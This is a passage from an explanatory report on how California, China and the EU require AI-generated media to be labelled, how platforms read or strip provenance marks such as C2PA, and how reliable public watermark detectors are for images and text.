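The current wording comes from AB 2713, another act of 30 September, which CalMatters (2026) also reproduces. A platform must detect provenance data, meaning a file's recorded history in a standard format. Its interface must reliably indicate whether that data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera. People must also be able to inspect the details on the platform, through a link, or by downloading the data. The platform must not knowingly strip the data from content that people upload, view or download, as far as technically feasible.

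AB 853 would have let platforms meet the inspection duty by offering the content for download with its provenance data attached. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) reports that copyright owners had privately raised concerns about piracy. People can now download the provenance data alone, in a format that is hard to attach to an unrelated file.

The interface must make the key facts, including the name of the AI system, "clearly and conspicuously available to users", and how much an ordinary viewer will see depends on how that phrase is interpreted. A caption reading "Made with AI" under each video would surely satisfy it. A small icon that opens a panel might too, because information can be available without being on display. The committee describes the law's aim as prominent display, which favours the caption, but the statute doesn't use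 those words. Until the Attorney General or a court settles the question, platforms have an incentive to choose the icon.

### One private video under both laws

Suppose a commuter asks a video generator for a realistic ten-second clip of the flooded station and posts it on a large social media platform for fun. She is not a professional. It is late January 2027, so California's platform duties are in force. The table shows which disclosures each law requires for viewers, depending on what she does with the clip.

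| What the commuter does | Viewer in China | Viewer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the file as the generator made it | A visible label from the generator, and a notice that the clip is AI-generated | The platform's indication that AI made it |
| Asks for a copy without a visible label and posts that | A notice that the clip is AI-generated | The same indication, as the generator owed no visible label anyway |
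| Screen-records the clean copy, losing the metadata, but declares that it is AI | A notice that the clip may be AI-generated | Nothing, unless a standard-format mark survives |
| Screen-records the clean copy and keeps quiet | A notice of suspicion if the platform detects traces of AI, otherwise nothing | Nothing, unless a standard-format mark survives |

In China the generator, the commuter and the platform all have duties. In California the Act gives the commuter no duty in any row, so the outcome depends on the generator's mark and the platform's software.

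If she posts the file unchanged, both laws should work. But in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of AI uploads that had standard marks. At that rate, about four in ten California viewers in the first two rows would see no label. The audit took place before platforms had any duty under California law, so the rate may rise.

A liar is most likely to be in the last row. She breaks the Chinese rules by not declaring the clip, and the generator's logs may help the police find her, but a viewer who believes the flood is real learns neither fact. In California the result depends on the generator's watermark. A good one would survive the screen recording, but the platform has no duty to act on the data unless it complies or interoperates with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. The provider's duty refers more loosely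 to "widely recognized industry standards", so a company's private watermark might satisfy the provider's duty while the platform could lawfully ignore it.

Becker wrote SB 1000 partly to close this kind of gap. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), he warns that platforms would never read a mark, or pass it on to users, if it didn't work with current standards. The amendment narrows the gap, but the two phrases still don't match.

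Disclosure also depends on where the commuter shares the clip. If she emails it or posts it on a small forum, California requires no notice, and viewers have only the verification tool. In China, a file that came straight from the generator would normally still carry its visible label.

### The case for each arrangement

The Chinese rules do most for people who have no detector and don't know that detectors exist. Content is supposed to carry a label, and if the label is lost, the platform is supposed to add a notice. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports the view of Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, that the aim is to curb false and harmful information as far as possible without affecting the user experience. The clean-copy rule leaves some room for artistic freedom, but less than the EU's treatment of art does. A satirist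 may work with unlabelled footage, but the Measures contain no lighter form of disclosure when she publishes it.

The Chinese regulators' announcement, reposted on zgm.cn, describes labels as a means of supervision and tracing as well as a way to alert people. A reference number in the file, combined with a company's logs, could identify the account that made an anonymous video. This is useful against fraud but dangerous for someone who makes a satirical video about an official. California's restrictions on personal information make its marks less useful for tracing, although a provider could in principle use the unique identifier to find the same kind of record.

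The first argument for California's reliance on hidden marks is that visible labels are impractical. TechNet, a technology trade group, praised SB 1000 for choosing hidden marks over what it called "unfeasible" visible labelling. But the original act required only that a visible label be offered as an option, and adding a caption to a picture is easy. Making the caption extraordinarily difficult to remove is much harder, but the act required that only as far as it was technically feasible. Feasibility is therefore a weak reason for deleting the option.

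Disability Rights California had a better objection to AI marking in general. People with conditions such as ALS, a disease that can take away speech, use AI voices to talk. A mark on their recordings could misdescribe their own words as synthetic and reveal that they are disabled. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029, with a $50,000 penalty for providers who falsely claim the exemption. Once the exemption ends, the hidden mark must record whether the system is assistive. This prevents the misdescription but may make the privacy problem worse, since anyone who reads the mark could infer the disability. A visible label would be worse still, because it would reach every listener.

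CITED objected to deleting the visible option, arguing that visible labels are the most accessible way for consumers to quickly discern where content came from. That is true, but the option, like the optional button in the EU's Code, did not protect against deception. The loss falls on honest users who share clips outside the big platforms. They can still type a caption, but they no longer have a right to a label that is hard to remove.

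Becker's main argument is that if some AI pictures have visible labels, people may take unlabelled pictures to be authentic and labelled ones to be suspect, whether or not either inference is justified. Experiments are needed to test this, but if people do reason this way, the argument counts equally against the notices that California platforms must provide from January, because viewers will also see pictures without a notice.

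California's answer is to mark real pictures as well. Devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must, by default and as far as technically feasible, embed a hidden mark in the photographs, video and audio they capture. Platforms could then show that a picture came from a camera, and an unmarked picture would appear to be of unknown origin. The change will take years because people keep their phones and cameras for a long time, and most photographs taken before 2028 will never have a mark.

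## What social media platforms do with machine-readable marks

When someone posts the ChatGPT picture of the flooded station on a social media platform, the platform sends their followers a copy it has made of the uploaded file. The copy has usually lost the signed metadata, and whether it comes with a label depends on what the platform's software did before making the copy.

### From upload to feed

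The platform has its best chance to read the metadata when the file arrives, because the metadata is still intact. The platform's software can look for a C2PA manifest or a simpler metadata field, and record in its own database that AI made the picture. The software then re-encodes the file by unpacking the picture into pixels and compressing them again, usually in several sizes so that the post loads quickly on any screen. The new copies contain the pixels and whatever metadata the platform chooses to carry over, which is often none. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that this breaks the chain of authenticity.

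To repair the chain, the platform would have to write and sign a new manifest recording that it had received a marked picture and compressed it. The old manifest wouldn't work because its hashes wouldn't match the compressed copy. A watermark usually survives compression without any action by the platform.

Finally, the platform labels the post, adds a line to a description that viewers have to open, or shows nothing. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped to build C2PA, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it. So an outsider who sees no label can't tell whether the software failed to detect the mark or the platform decided not to show it.

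If a follower downloads the picture and posts it on another platform, that platform receives the re-encoded copy, which lacks the metadata. To judge whether the picture is AI-generated, it can rely only on a watermark, if there is one, the follower's word, or a guess from how the picture looks.

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the published policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025. Nine, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, described finding AI content through signals that the generator had embedded. Pinterest also described classifiers, programs that analyze the picture itself when it has no obvious marker.

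### Two places to write the same thing

The simpler field, Digital Source Type, comes from the photo vocabulary of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. It describes how an image was made, and its term for the output of a generative model is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Meta's image generator writes this term into the file's ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google use the same vocabulary but put it inside a signed C2PA manifest. A program that checks only one of these places will miss labels stored in the other.

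IPTC reported that in March 2026, judging by which files got labels, Instagram seemed to check photo metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest checked both, but it couldn't interpret Google's C2PA manifests, which were more complex than OpenAI's and followed a different version of the specification. As a result, LinkedIn recognised all the files from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, and Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's files but not Google's.

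Meta had promised more than this in an announcement that IPTC quotes. It said it was building tools to identify the "AI generated" information in both standards, so that it could label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe and others. IPTC advises makers of AI generators to write the term in both places. This would take them little effort, and they wouldn't have to wait for every platform to fix its software.

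Some generators now use a third format, a metadata field named "AIGC". Rijsbosch and colleagues examined files from ten generators in September 2026 and found this field, but no readable C2PA manifest, in the two files from Kling and the one from HappyHorse. The four platforms in their test labelled only 4 of the 11 uploads of these three files.

### Four tests with files straight from the generator

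The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of one video that the newspaper made with Sora, OpenAI's video app. The newspaper confirmed that the video's Content Credentials named OpenAI as the issuer, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

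One video is a poor basis for estimating how often platforms label AI content. Meta and Pinterest had promised to label AI images but not video, so the lack of a label on this video is weak evidence of how they treated images. The test is better evidence about whether platforms strip manifests, because they process uploads automatically, and software that drops the manifest from one ordinary video probably drops it from most.

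For an audit published in October 2025, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta of Indicator made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. TikTok labelled only AI videos made with its in-app tool, although it had announced 17 months earlier that it would automatically label content from other platforms (EU DisinfoLab, 2024). Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

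Mantzarlis repeated the exercise in March 2026, posting more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. Indicator reports that whether a file was labelled depended on how he had made it, the upload device and the platform. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%. That rate would be expected if each platform missed the files from one of the three companies, as IPTC's account of the two standards suggests.

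Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 17 files from ten AI generators, each a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street. Four freely available checking methods had found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used an empty account to post all the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

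| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The September paper's abstract gives a slightly low labelling rate, 61%, for content with standard provenance signals. The 59 uploads behind that figure include seven uploads of two Luma files in which the researchers found only a visible watermark. Without those seven, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 marked uploads, or 65%. Instagram still labelled the Luma image and YouTube the Luma video, so either these platforms can read something that the four checking methods can't, or their software recognised the content from its appearance.

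### What came back on download

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, and ran the same four checks again. Most of the original marks seemed to be gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools detect. That fits with how watermarks work, but Google's tool had detected a SynthID watermark in only 4 of the 17 files before upload (both files from Gemini and the images from ChatGPT and Runway). The other 11 marked files depended on metadata, so few files still had a detectable mark after upload.

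TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new mark to downloaded files to match its own labels. The mark appeared in both the metadata and the public C2PA checker. YouTube added one for some posts. A TikTok video reposted on Instagram can therefore arrive with a readable mark even though TikTok discarded the original one. China's rules require this arrangement of platforms. The arrangement only works if TikTok recognised the video as AI-generated.

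### Why the rates don't line up

The percentages in these tests depend heavily on which files the testers chose. In September the platforms labelled all seven uploads of Gemini's files (100%) but one of the seven uploads of Kling's (14%). None of the audits weights the generators by how many people use them, so the 61% isn't the chance that a typical AI picture gets a label.

Indicator's 105 Instagram uploads are closer to a handful of separate cases than to 105, because they came from three companies' tools, and software that can't read a company's mark will miss every file with that mark. The September test covers more generators, but with only one or two files from each, on one account and one day, it can't show whether a missed file reflects a gap in the software or a temporary fault.

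The tests also differ in their dates and in their mix of images and videos. In all of them, the testers uploaded files as the generators had made them, whereas someone trying to pass off a generated picture as real can post a screenshot of it. The rates therefore show what happens to honest or careless uploads.

Only the platforms know how much they label overall, and their figures leave out unlabelled AI items, so the share that gets a label can't be calculated. Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, for example, reports more than 360 million labelled items that people saw on Facebook, and more than 330 million on Instagram, over 29 days in October 2024.

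### Deepfakes already in the feed

In the second half of their audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues studied public posts, which are closer to what users encounter. At the end of August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms using 20 search terms. Fifteen terms concerned subjects where fakes could do public harm, such as "war", "explosion" and "politician", and five concerned AI itself. They then drew a random sample of 500 posts, and at least two researchers judged whether each one met the EU's definition of a deep fake.

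Of the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, 43 were identified as deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. If the 43 were a simple random sample, true labeling rates from about 20% to 48% would be plausible. The median deepfake in the whole sample had 160,000 views.

The 33% doesn't measure how well platforms read marks. The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count includes labels that creators added with the platform's own labelling tool. In the full dataset, creators had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. Marks and detection software may therefore account for labels on fewer than 14 of the 43 files. No one knows how many of the 43 files had a mark when uploaded, so a missing label could also mean that the generator added no mark, that the poster or an earlier platform stripped it, or that this platform ignored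 it.

The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts that the researchers could not confirm as AI-generated. If those labels were correct, the platforms caught some fakes that careful human viewers missed.

A case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, shows how a fake can go unlabeled. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page presenting itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the post received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times. Meta's software put it in a queue for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it.

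Meta told the Board that it could automatically label only still images, using their metadata. Video and audio got the ordinary label only if the uploader declared them or Meta's policy staff applied it, and this uploader had declared nothing. Meta has stronger labels for content that could seriously mislead the public, but its staff must apply them by hand. They looked at the video only after the Board had taken the case, and by then they thought too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label. It also asked Meta to show Content Credentials clearly wherever they are available.

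### Whether labelling is getting better

Platforms are getting better at labelling marked files, and Instagram is improving fastest. In March, Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and didn't seem to read C2PA. In September, it labelled all 11 files that had a verifiable C2PA manifest. It also labelled six of the eight videos, although Meta had told the Oversight Board that it couldn't label video automatically.

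Indicator's two audits are the most natural comparison over time, since Mantzarlis ran both on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October. Part of the increase was due to the generators, because Google had begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently, which gave platforms more marks to read.

TikTok's progress is less even. It joined the C2PA steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). Two months later it labelled 7 of the 11 files that carried a C2PA manifest and missed both of OpenAI's. YouTube also missed OpenAI's video in September, though IPTC had reported that it labelled all of OpenAI's output in March. Rijsbosch and colleagues made their video through OpenAI's site for developers, and a difference between that site and the consumer app could explain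 the miss.

AI labels are becoming easier to see, at least on YouTube. In May 2026, YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that it would move the label for realistic AI content out of the description, to a place below the player for long videos and onto the picture itself for short ones. But in the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected that August, viewers could see only 82% of YouTube's AI labels and 60% of Instagram's without opening the description. Every label they found on TikTok and X was directly visible.

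Across the full dataset, newer posts are more likely to have a label than older ones, and the share of labeled posts on YouTube jumps from July 2026 onwards. That could mean better detection, since YouTube started using a new detection system in May. It could also mean that people are uploading more AI content, which the researchers can't rule out because they don't know how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-generated.

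### Why platforms drop the metadata

Privacy and file size are the usual explanations for why platforms strip these marks. Public evidence for both is thin and mostly concerns ordinary photo metadata from before AI marks were common. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, cites a digital forensics text on Facebook removing metadata for privacy and a post by Twitter's engineers about a compression process that strips metadata.

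Privacy is a good reason for platforms to remove some of a photograph's metadata, but not all of it. Phones can record where each photograph was taken, and a platform that passed this on would reveal many users' home addresses. But the platform could delete the location and keep the field that identifies a picture as AI-generated. A C2PA manifest is harder to handle because it may contain details of the uploader's editing, and the platform can't remove parts of a signed record without invalidating the signature. It could still sign a short new record of its own.

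Platforms compress pictures to reduce file size, but file size is a weak reason to drop a mark. IPTC's term takes up a few dozen characters. TikTok also compresses videos, but still writes a mark into the copies people download.

### Real photographs with an AI label

Platforms also risk labelling real content as AI, as Meta did soon after it began to read marks. In May 2024 it introduced the label "Made with AI", and photographers found it on their pictures. Mezha.Media, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, said that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, saw the label on one of his photographs and suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. The label also appeared on a photograph of the Kolkata Knight Riders, an Indian cricket team.

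PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024) examined image files to find what triggered the label. One of Adobe's AI editing tools had written C2PA data into the photograph, including the name of Adobe's image generator, Firefly. Another AI tool, Generative Remove, left no such data. If two photographers each used AI to erase a lamp post, Instagram could therefore treat their photos differently depending on which tool they had used.

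The mark in the first photograph was accurate, since an AI tool had altered part of the picture. The metadata recorded that the edit was a retouch of one area, but Meta's label applied to the whole photograph. Better detection would have put the same wrong label on more retouched photographs.

Meta responded to user feedback by replacing its "Made with AI" label with "AI info", to cover content that people had either made or edited with AI, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new label is rarely false, but it tells viewers much less. It can appear on both a news photograph with a speck of dust removed and a fabricated scene of a flood, and viewers have to tap on it to learn more. Meta's figures for October 2024 suggest that they did so about once in every 15,000 times a label appeared.

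Mistakes are a bigger risk when software guesses from the picture itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people upload a million pictures, of which 100,000 are AI-generated. A classifier that catches 80% of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would label 80,000 pictures correctly and 9,000 wrongly, so about one label in ten would be false. Platforms therefore have reason to treat a classifier's guess more cautiously than a signed manifest. YouTube does so by letting creators remove a label that comes from its detection system, but not one based on C2PA metadata for fully AI-generated content or on the use of YouTube's own AI tools.

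Gao and colleagues found that only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal an AI label mistakenly applied to their own work. YouTube's option to remove a label improves on that. X is now testing automatic detection too, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026).

On 2 December 2026, Meta began requiring creators on Instagram and Facebook to label realistic AI images, as it already did for video and audio. When the platforms detect unlabeled realistic AI content, they limit its reach and notify the creator, and they stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, given how much harmful AI content it has left up.

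In *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) expects more false positives, and Instagram acknowledges that its systems may not always be right. A creator who has lost reach can ask for a review or declare that the content is AI-generated. A photographer whose real photo of an ongoing flood is flagged may not want to wait for a review. If she falsely declares the photo AI-generated to regain her reach, viewers will see an AI label on a real flood, and Meta's records will show that she confirmed it.

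## Can people check a mark for themselves?

If no platform has put a notice on the picture of the flooded station, a suspicious viewer can save it and run it through a detector. This is the only way a hidden mark can serve as a disclosure to her. The European Commission relies on such checks when it treats the detector's result as the information that the AI Act requires the public to be given, and California requires providers to offer a free detection tool. Both laws depend on detectors that work and that ordinary people can use.

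### Six detectors among thirteen companies

Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS took a census of these tools after the EU and California duties began in August 2026. They chose companies that had passed California's original threshold of a million monthly users, according to estimates from the web traffic firms Semrush and Similarweb. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. They added TikTok because it is a huge platform with AI features, and left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos.

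Seven of the thirteen didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector, which Indicator considers an apparent breach of the law. That looks right for California, where the duty applied at once to companies of this size, but it is less clear for the EU, where systems already on the market had until 2 December. Some of the seven may also have thought they didn't need their own tool, because anyone can read C2PA metadata with a public checker. The EU's Code of Practice accepts third-party detectors, and California has done so since 30 September. People may therefore have been able to check pictures from some of the seven. The census also left out smaller providers, which have less money to build detectors and must now offer the public a tool in California too, since the state dropped its size threshold.

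The other six had a detector, but only one of those recognised every image made by its own company's generator. The full results cover 243 tests. Recognising these images should be a detector's easiest task, because the company chooses the mark, adds it, and holds any key needed to read it. A detector fails this standard whether it misses one image or dozens, so the finding doesn't show how many the other five missed.

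Some misses happen because a picture was changed after it was generated. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports in a guide for journalists that Reuters tested Meta's detector in July and found that it missed some of Meta's own images after a common edit. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits but could be lost after a heavy one.

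### Finding the right tool

The viewer first has to guess which company's generator made the flood. These are some of the tools she could try, as the EBU and the companies describe them.

| Company | What the public can check | What the tool looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio, through the Gemini app | SynthID watermark, Content Credentials |
| OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs | SynthID watermark, Content Credentials |
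| Meta | Images, video and audio, by upload or public link | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal |
| TikTok | Images and video | Content Credentials, invisible watermarks |
| Anthropic | Files | Claude's Content Credentials |

Each tool looks mainly for its own company's marks, and the exceptions keep changing. In March 2026, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warned users that Gemini could recognise only Google's content, although other companies had started to adopt SynthID. By September, Google's tool was detecting the watermark in images from ChatGPT and Runway, according to a test by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The EBU's guide still describes the tool as working only on Google's output. Even a guide written for newsrooms is out of date, so a casual user is unlikely to know which marks a tool has checked for when it finds none.

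To use Google's tool, a person uploads a picture to the Gemini chatbot and asks whether AI made it. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write the answer. The answer therefore mixes a measurement with a language model's opinion, and the user may not be able to tell which she is getting. In January 2026, reporters from The Intercept (2026) asked about a doctored image that the White House had posted on X. The first answer was that the image had markers of manipulation with Google's AI tools, but the third was that Google's AI had not made it. If the reporters uploaded the same file each time, the watermark can't have changed, so the fault probably lay in how the chatbot ran the check or described the result.

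OpenAI's checker avoids this problem by reporting plainly whether it found C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark, or no supported signal.

### Who uses them

IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and that people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items. The ratio is crude, because Google began marking images in 2023, long before it opened the check to everyone, and people also check pictures that have no mark. Many marked pictures also never reach a stranger, but even if nine in ten stayed private, there would still be only one check for every 200 of the rest.

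Google is trying to reduce the steps involved by adding the check to Search and its Chrome browser, so that viewers wouldn't have to save the picture and open another app. The Code of Practice also encourages signatories to build detection into platforms.

We can't tell from Google's total who made the 50 million checks. The companies have courted journalists and fact-checkers most. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced Google's separate detector website, which went first to journalists and other early testers. The EBU recommends that newsrooms use such tools for a first check, but says they still need ordinary verification, such as finding the original source. The Code also helps a little, because a user can ask for a signed copy of a detection result, with a timestamp and a hash of the file, so a fact-checker can prove later what she tested and when.

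Organisations that handle many files need a checker that their own software can call, rather than a web page. OpenAI has offered its checker in this form since July, which suits a news agency with thousands of incoming pictures. Some AI developers check for marks so that they can filter marked files out of their training data, because models trained on generated material can pick up its faults.

### What a valid signature proves

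The sample result in OpenAI's instructions for developers shows roughly what a viewer would get if OpenAI's checker found Content Credentials in the flood picture. In the sample, a manifest was detected, its state is "trusted", the issuer is OpenAI, and the entry includes the model and the time. The watermark has a separate entry, so one signal can be present without the other.

"Trusted" here means only that the signature matches OpenAI's certificate and the file matches the hashes in the record. Unless someone has stolen OpenAI's signing key, the viewer can conclude that OpenAI signed this record and that the file hasn't changed since.

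She can't conclude that the picture is true. According to OpenAI's help page, a positive result doesn't establish whether the content is accurate, legally owned or in the right context, who made it and why, or whether anyone edited it. The signature breaks if the file changes after signing, but it doesn't cover earlier changes, such as edits made to a picture before it was uploaded to ChatGPT for retouching.

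These limits hardly matter for an AI picture of a flood that never happened, because a mark showing that OpenAI's tool made it tells viewers what they wanted to know. They matter more for real photographs. A camera might sign a picture of a flooded station in 2024, and someone might repost it in 2026 as last night's flood. The signature would still be valid. The date in the manifest would expose the trick, but only to someone who opened the manifest and compared it with the caption.

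A valid mark can also make human work look AI-generated. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attaches Content Credentials to files it creates or converts. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may appear on material that came from somewhere else, since people use Claude to proofread, translate and convert files. A charity that asks Claude to convert its own chart to another format may get back a chart signed by Claude. The signed record is correct, because Claude did process the file, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that AI invented the figures.

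### When the detector finds nothing

More often, the tool will find no mark. The picture may then be a real photograph, or it may be an AI picture that has lost its mark, was made before the marking system existed, or came from a company whose marks the tool doesn't read. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore says its tool gives no definite answer when it finds no signal.

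A made-up example shows how little a viewer learns when a detector finds no mark. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 suspicious pictures are AI-generated, one company's generator made a quarter of those 300, and that company's detector still finds the mark in 40% of the pictures its generator made. The detector then flags 30 of the 1,000 pictures, and 270 of the remaining 970 are AI-generated. A blank result should therefore lower the viewer's estimate of the chance that her picture is AI-generated from 30% to about 28%. A shared detector that read every company's marks equally well would lower it only to about 20%.

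A check that finds no mark can still do harm if people take it as proof that the content is real. For example, someone claiming the fake flood is real can truthfully post that Google's detector found nothing.

Some programs guess whether a picture is AI-generated from its appearance, so they don't need a mark. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave five such programs 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the US and Iran. ScamAI wrongly called six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT three, and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the programs, but ten wrong verdicts out of 75 are reason to worry about relying on whichever program comes up first in a web search.

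Recordings from conflicts are often hard for detection tools to judge. WITNESS (2025) reports that the tools are very accurate when someone speaks directly to the camera with clear sound, as in a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, but that most manipulated media online isn't like that. Since March 2023 WITNESS has run a service that passes suspicious recordings to forensic experts, and people in countries including Sudan, Venezuela, Georgia and India have used it. These people have a strong need to know whether a recording is real and often have no mark to read, so better public detectors would only partly replace the experts.

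### How certain a text detector can be

For copied text a reader depends entirely on the watermark, so it matters how often a detector would wrongly flag something a person wrote.

The score *z* that explained the Code's 200-token minimum gives the answer for the simplest design, which Adobe traces to a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The model slightly favours a secret half of the vocabulary, the "green" words, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a text's green words exceed chance. (Strictly, the unit is a token, but "word" will do here.)

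Suppose a stronger watermark raises the green share to 65%. Each word a person writes adds ½ × ½ = ¼ to the variance of the green-word count, if the words are independent. The standard deviation is therefore √(200/4) ≈ 7.07 for 200 words and √(50/4) ≈ 3.54 for 50.

| | 200 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Green words expected by chance | 100 | 25 |
| Green words in typical marked text | 130 | 32.5 |
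| Score *z* | 30 / 7.07 = 4.24 | 7.5 / 3.54 = 2.12 |
| Chance that human text scores as high | about 1 in 89,000 | about 1 in 59 |
| False alarms in a million human texts | about 11 | about 17,000 |

The watermark is equally strong in both columns. The score grows with the square root of the length, so cutting the length to a quarter halves the score and raises the chance of a false alarm about 1,500-fold.

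A stricter threshold would prevent false alarms in short texts, but the detector would miss more marked passages. To match the error rate in the 200-word column with only 50 words, it would have to require 40 green words, and fewer than 2% of marked passages would contain that many.

How much 17,000 errors matter depends on the use. A developer filtering training data loses 1.7% of the human texts, which is probably acceptable. But suppose a website wants to publicly tag AI-written comments and has 100,000 marked 50-word comments among a million human ones. At a threshold of 2.12, the detector would tag about half the marked comments, or 50,000, along with 17,000 human ones, so about a quarter of the tags would be false.

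Running several companies' detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent detectors each have a false alarm rate of 1 in 59, a human-written text has about a 16% chance of setting off at least one.

Real watermarks vary more than this simple model suggests. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words replace the random number that would otherwise settle each word choice, and the detector checks whether the words fit the key. Claude's watermark therefore doesn't use fixed boosts for half the vocabulary. The detector still becomes more confident as the text gets longer, but the text must also offer choices between words. When only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the watermark can't hide a pattern there. In the simple model, a 200-word factual passage with a green share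 of only 55% would score 1.41, and about one human text in 13 would score at least as high.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates the point with a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily be swapped for others. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, and four match in the ordinary one. Seven out of eight also scores 2.12, but the bell curve gives a poor estimate of the probability with so few words. Counting the possibilities directly gives a 9 in 256 chance, or about 1 in 28, of at least seven matches in unmarked text.

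*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's published figures for its own text watermark. The detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when it aims for a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million human texts, far more than the 11 in the table. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold, but the detector would then catch fewer marked passages. Detection falls to 17% when a quarter of the words change, so moderately edited text mostly escapes it, and a blank result for text is at least as uninformative as one for a picture.

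### Should only experts have the text detector?

The Code lets signatories restrict their text detectors to verified experts, and the two largest examples so far follow that pattern. OpenAI is starting with researchers, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Anthropic gives access to eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and to some business customers that must check their own output.

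The false alarms are a good reason for caution. If anyone could paste a neighbour's 50-word post into a detector with a threshold of 2.12, many people would face accusations based on a 1-in-59 coincidence. Letting only experts use the detector doesn't make any single result more reliable, because the false alarm rate per text is the same whoever runs the check. But it helps if experts check fewer texts or treat a result as a lead to follow up. A fact-checker already investigating a network of fake accounts can combine a weak score with posting times and account histories.

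Educational organisations fit this justification badly. They have a reason to check everything they receive, and the people they check have a lot to lose. If students wrote 100,000 essays themselves and their university ran them all through a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written text, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 essays. Brookings, a US think tank, says even a 1% error rate is probably too high for education. Yet the Code lists educational organisations among the experts who must get access. The risk seems to depend more on how long the text is and how the result is used than on who has access.

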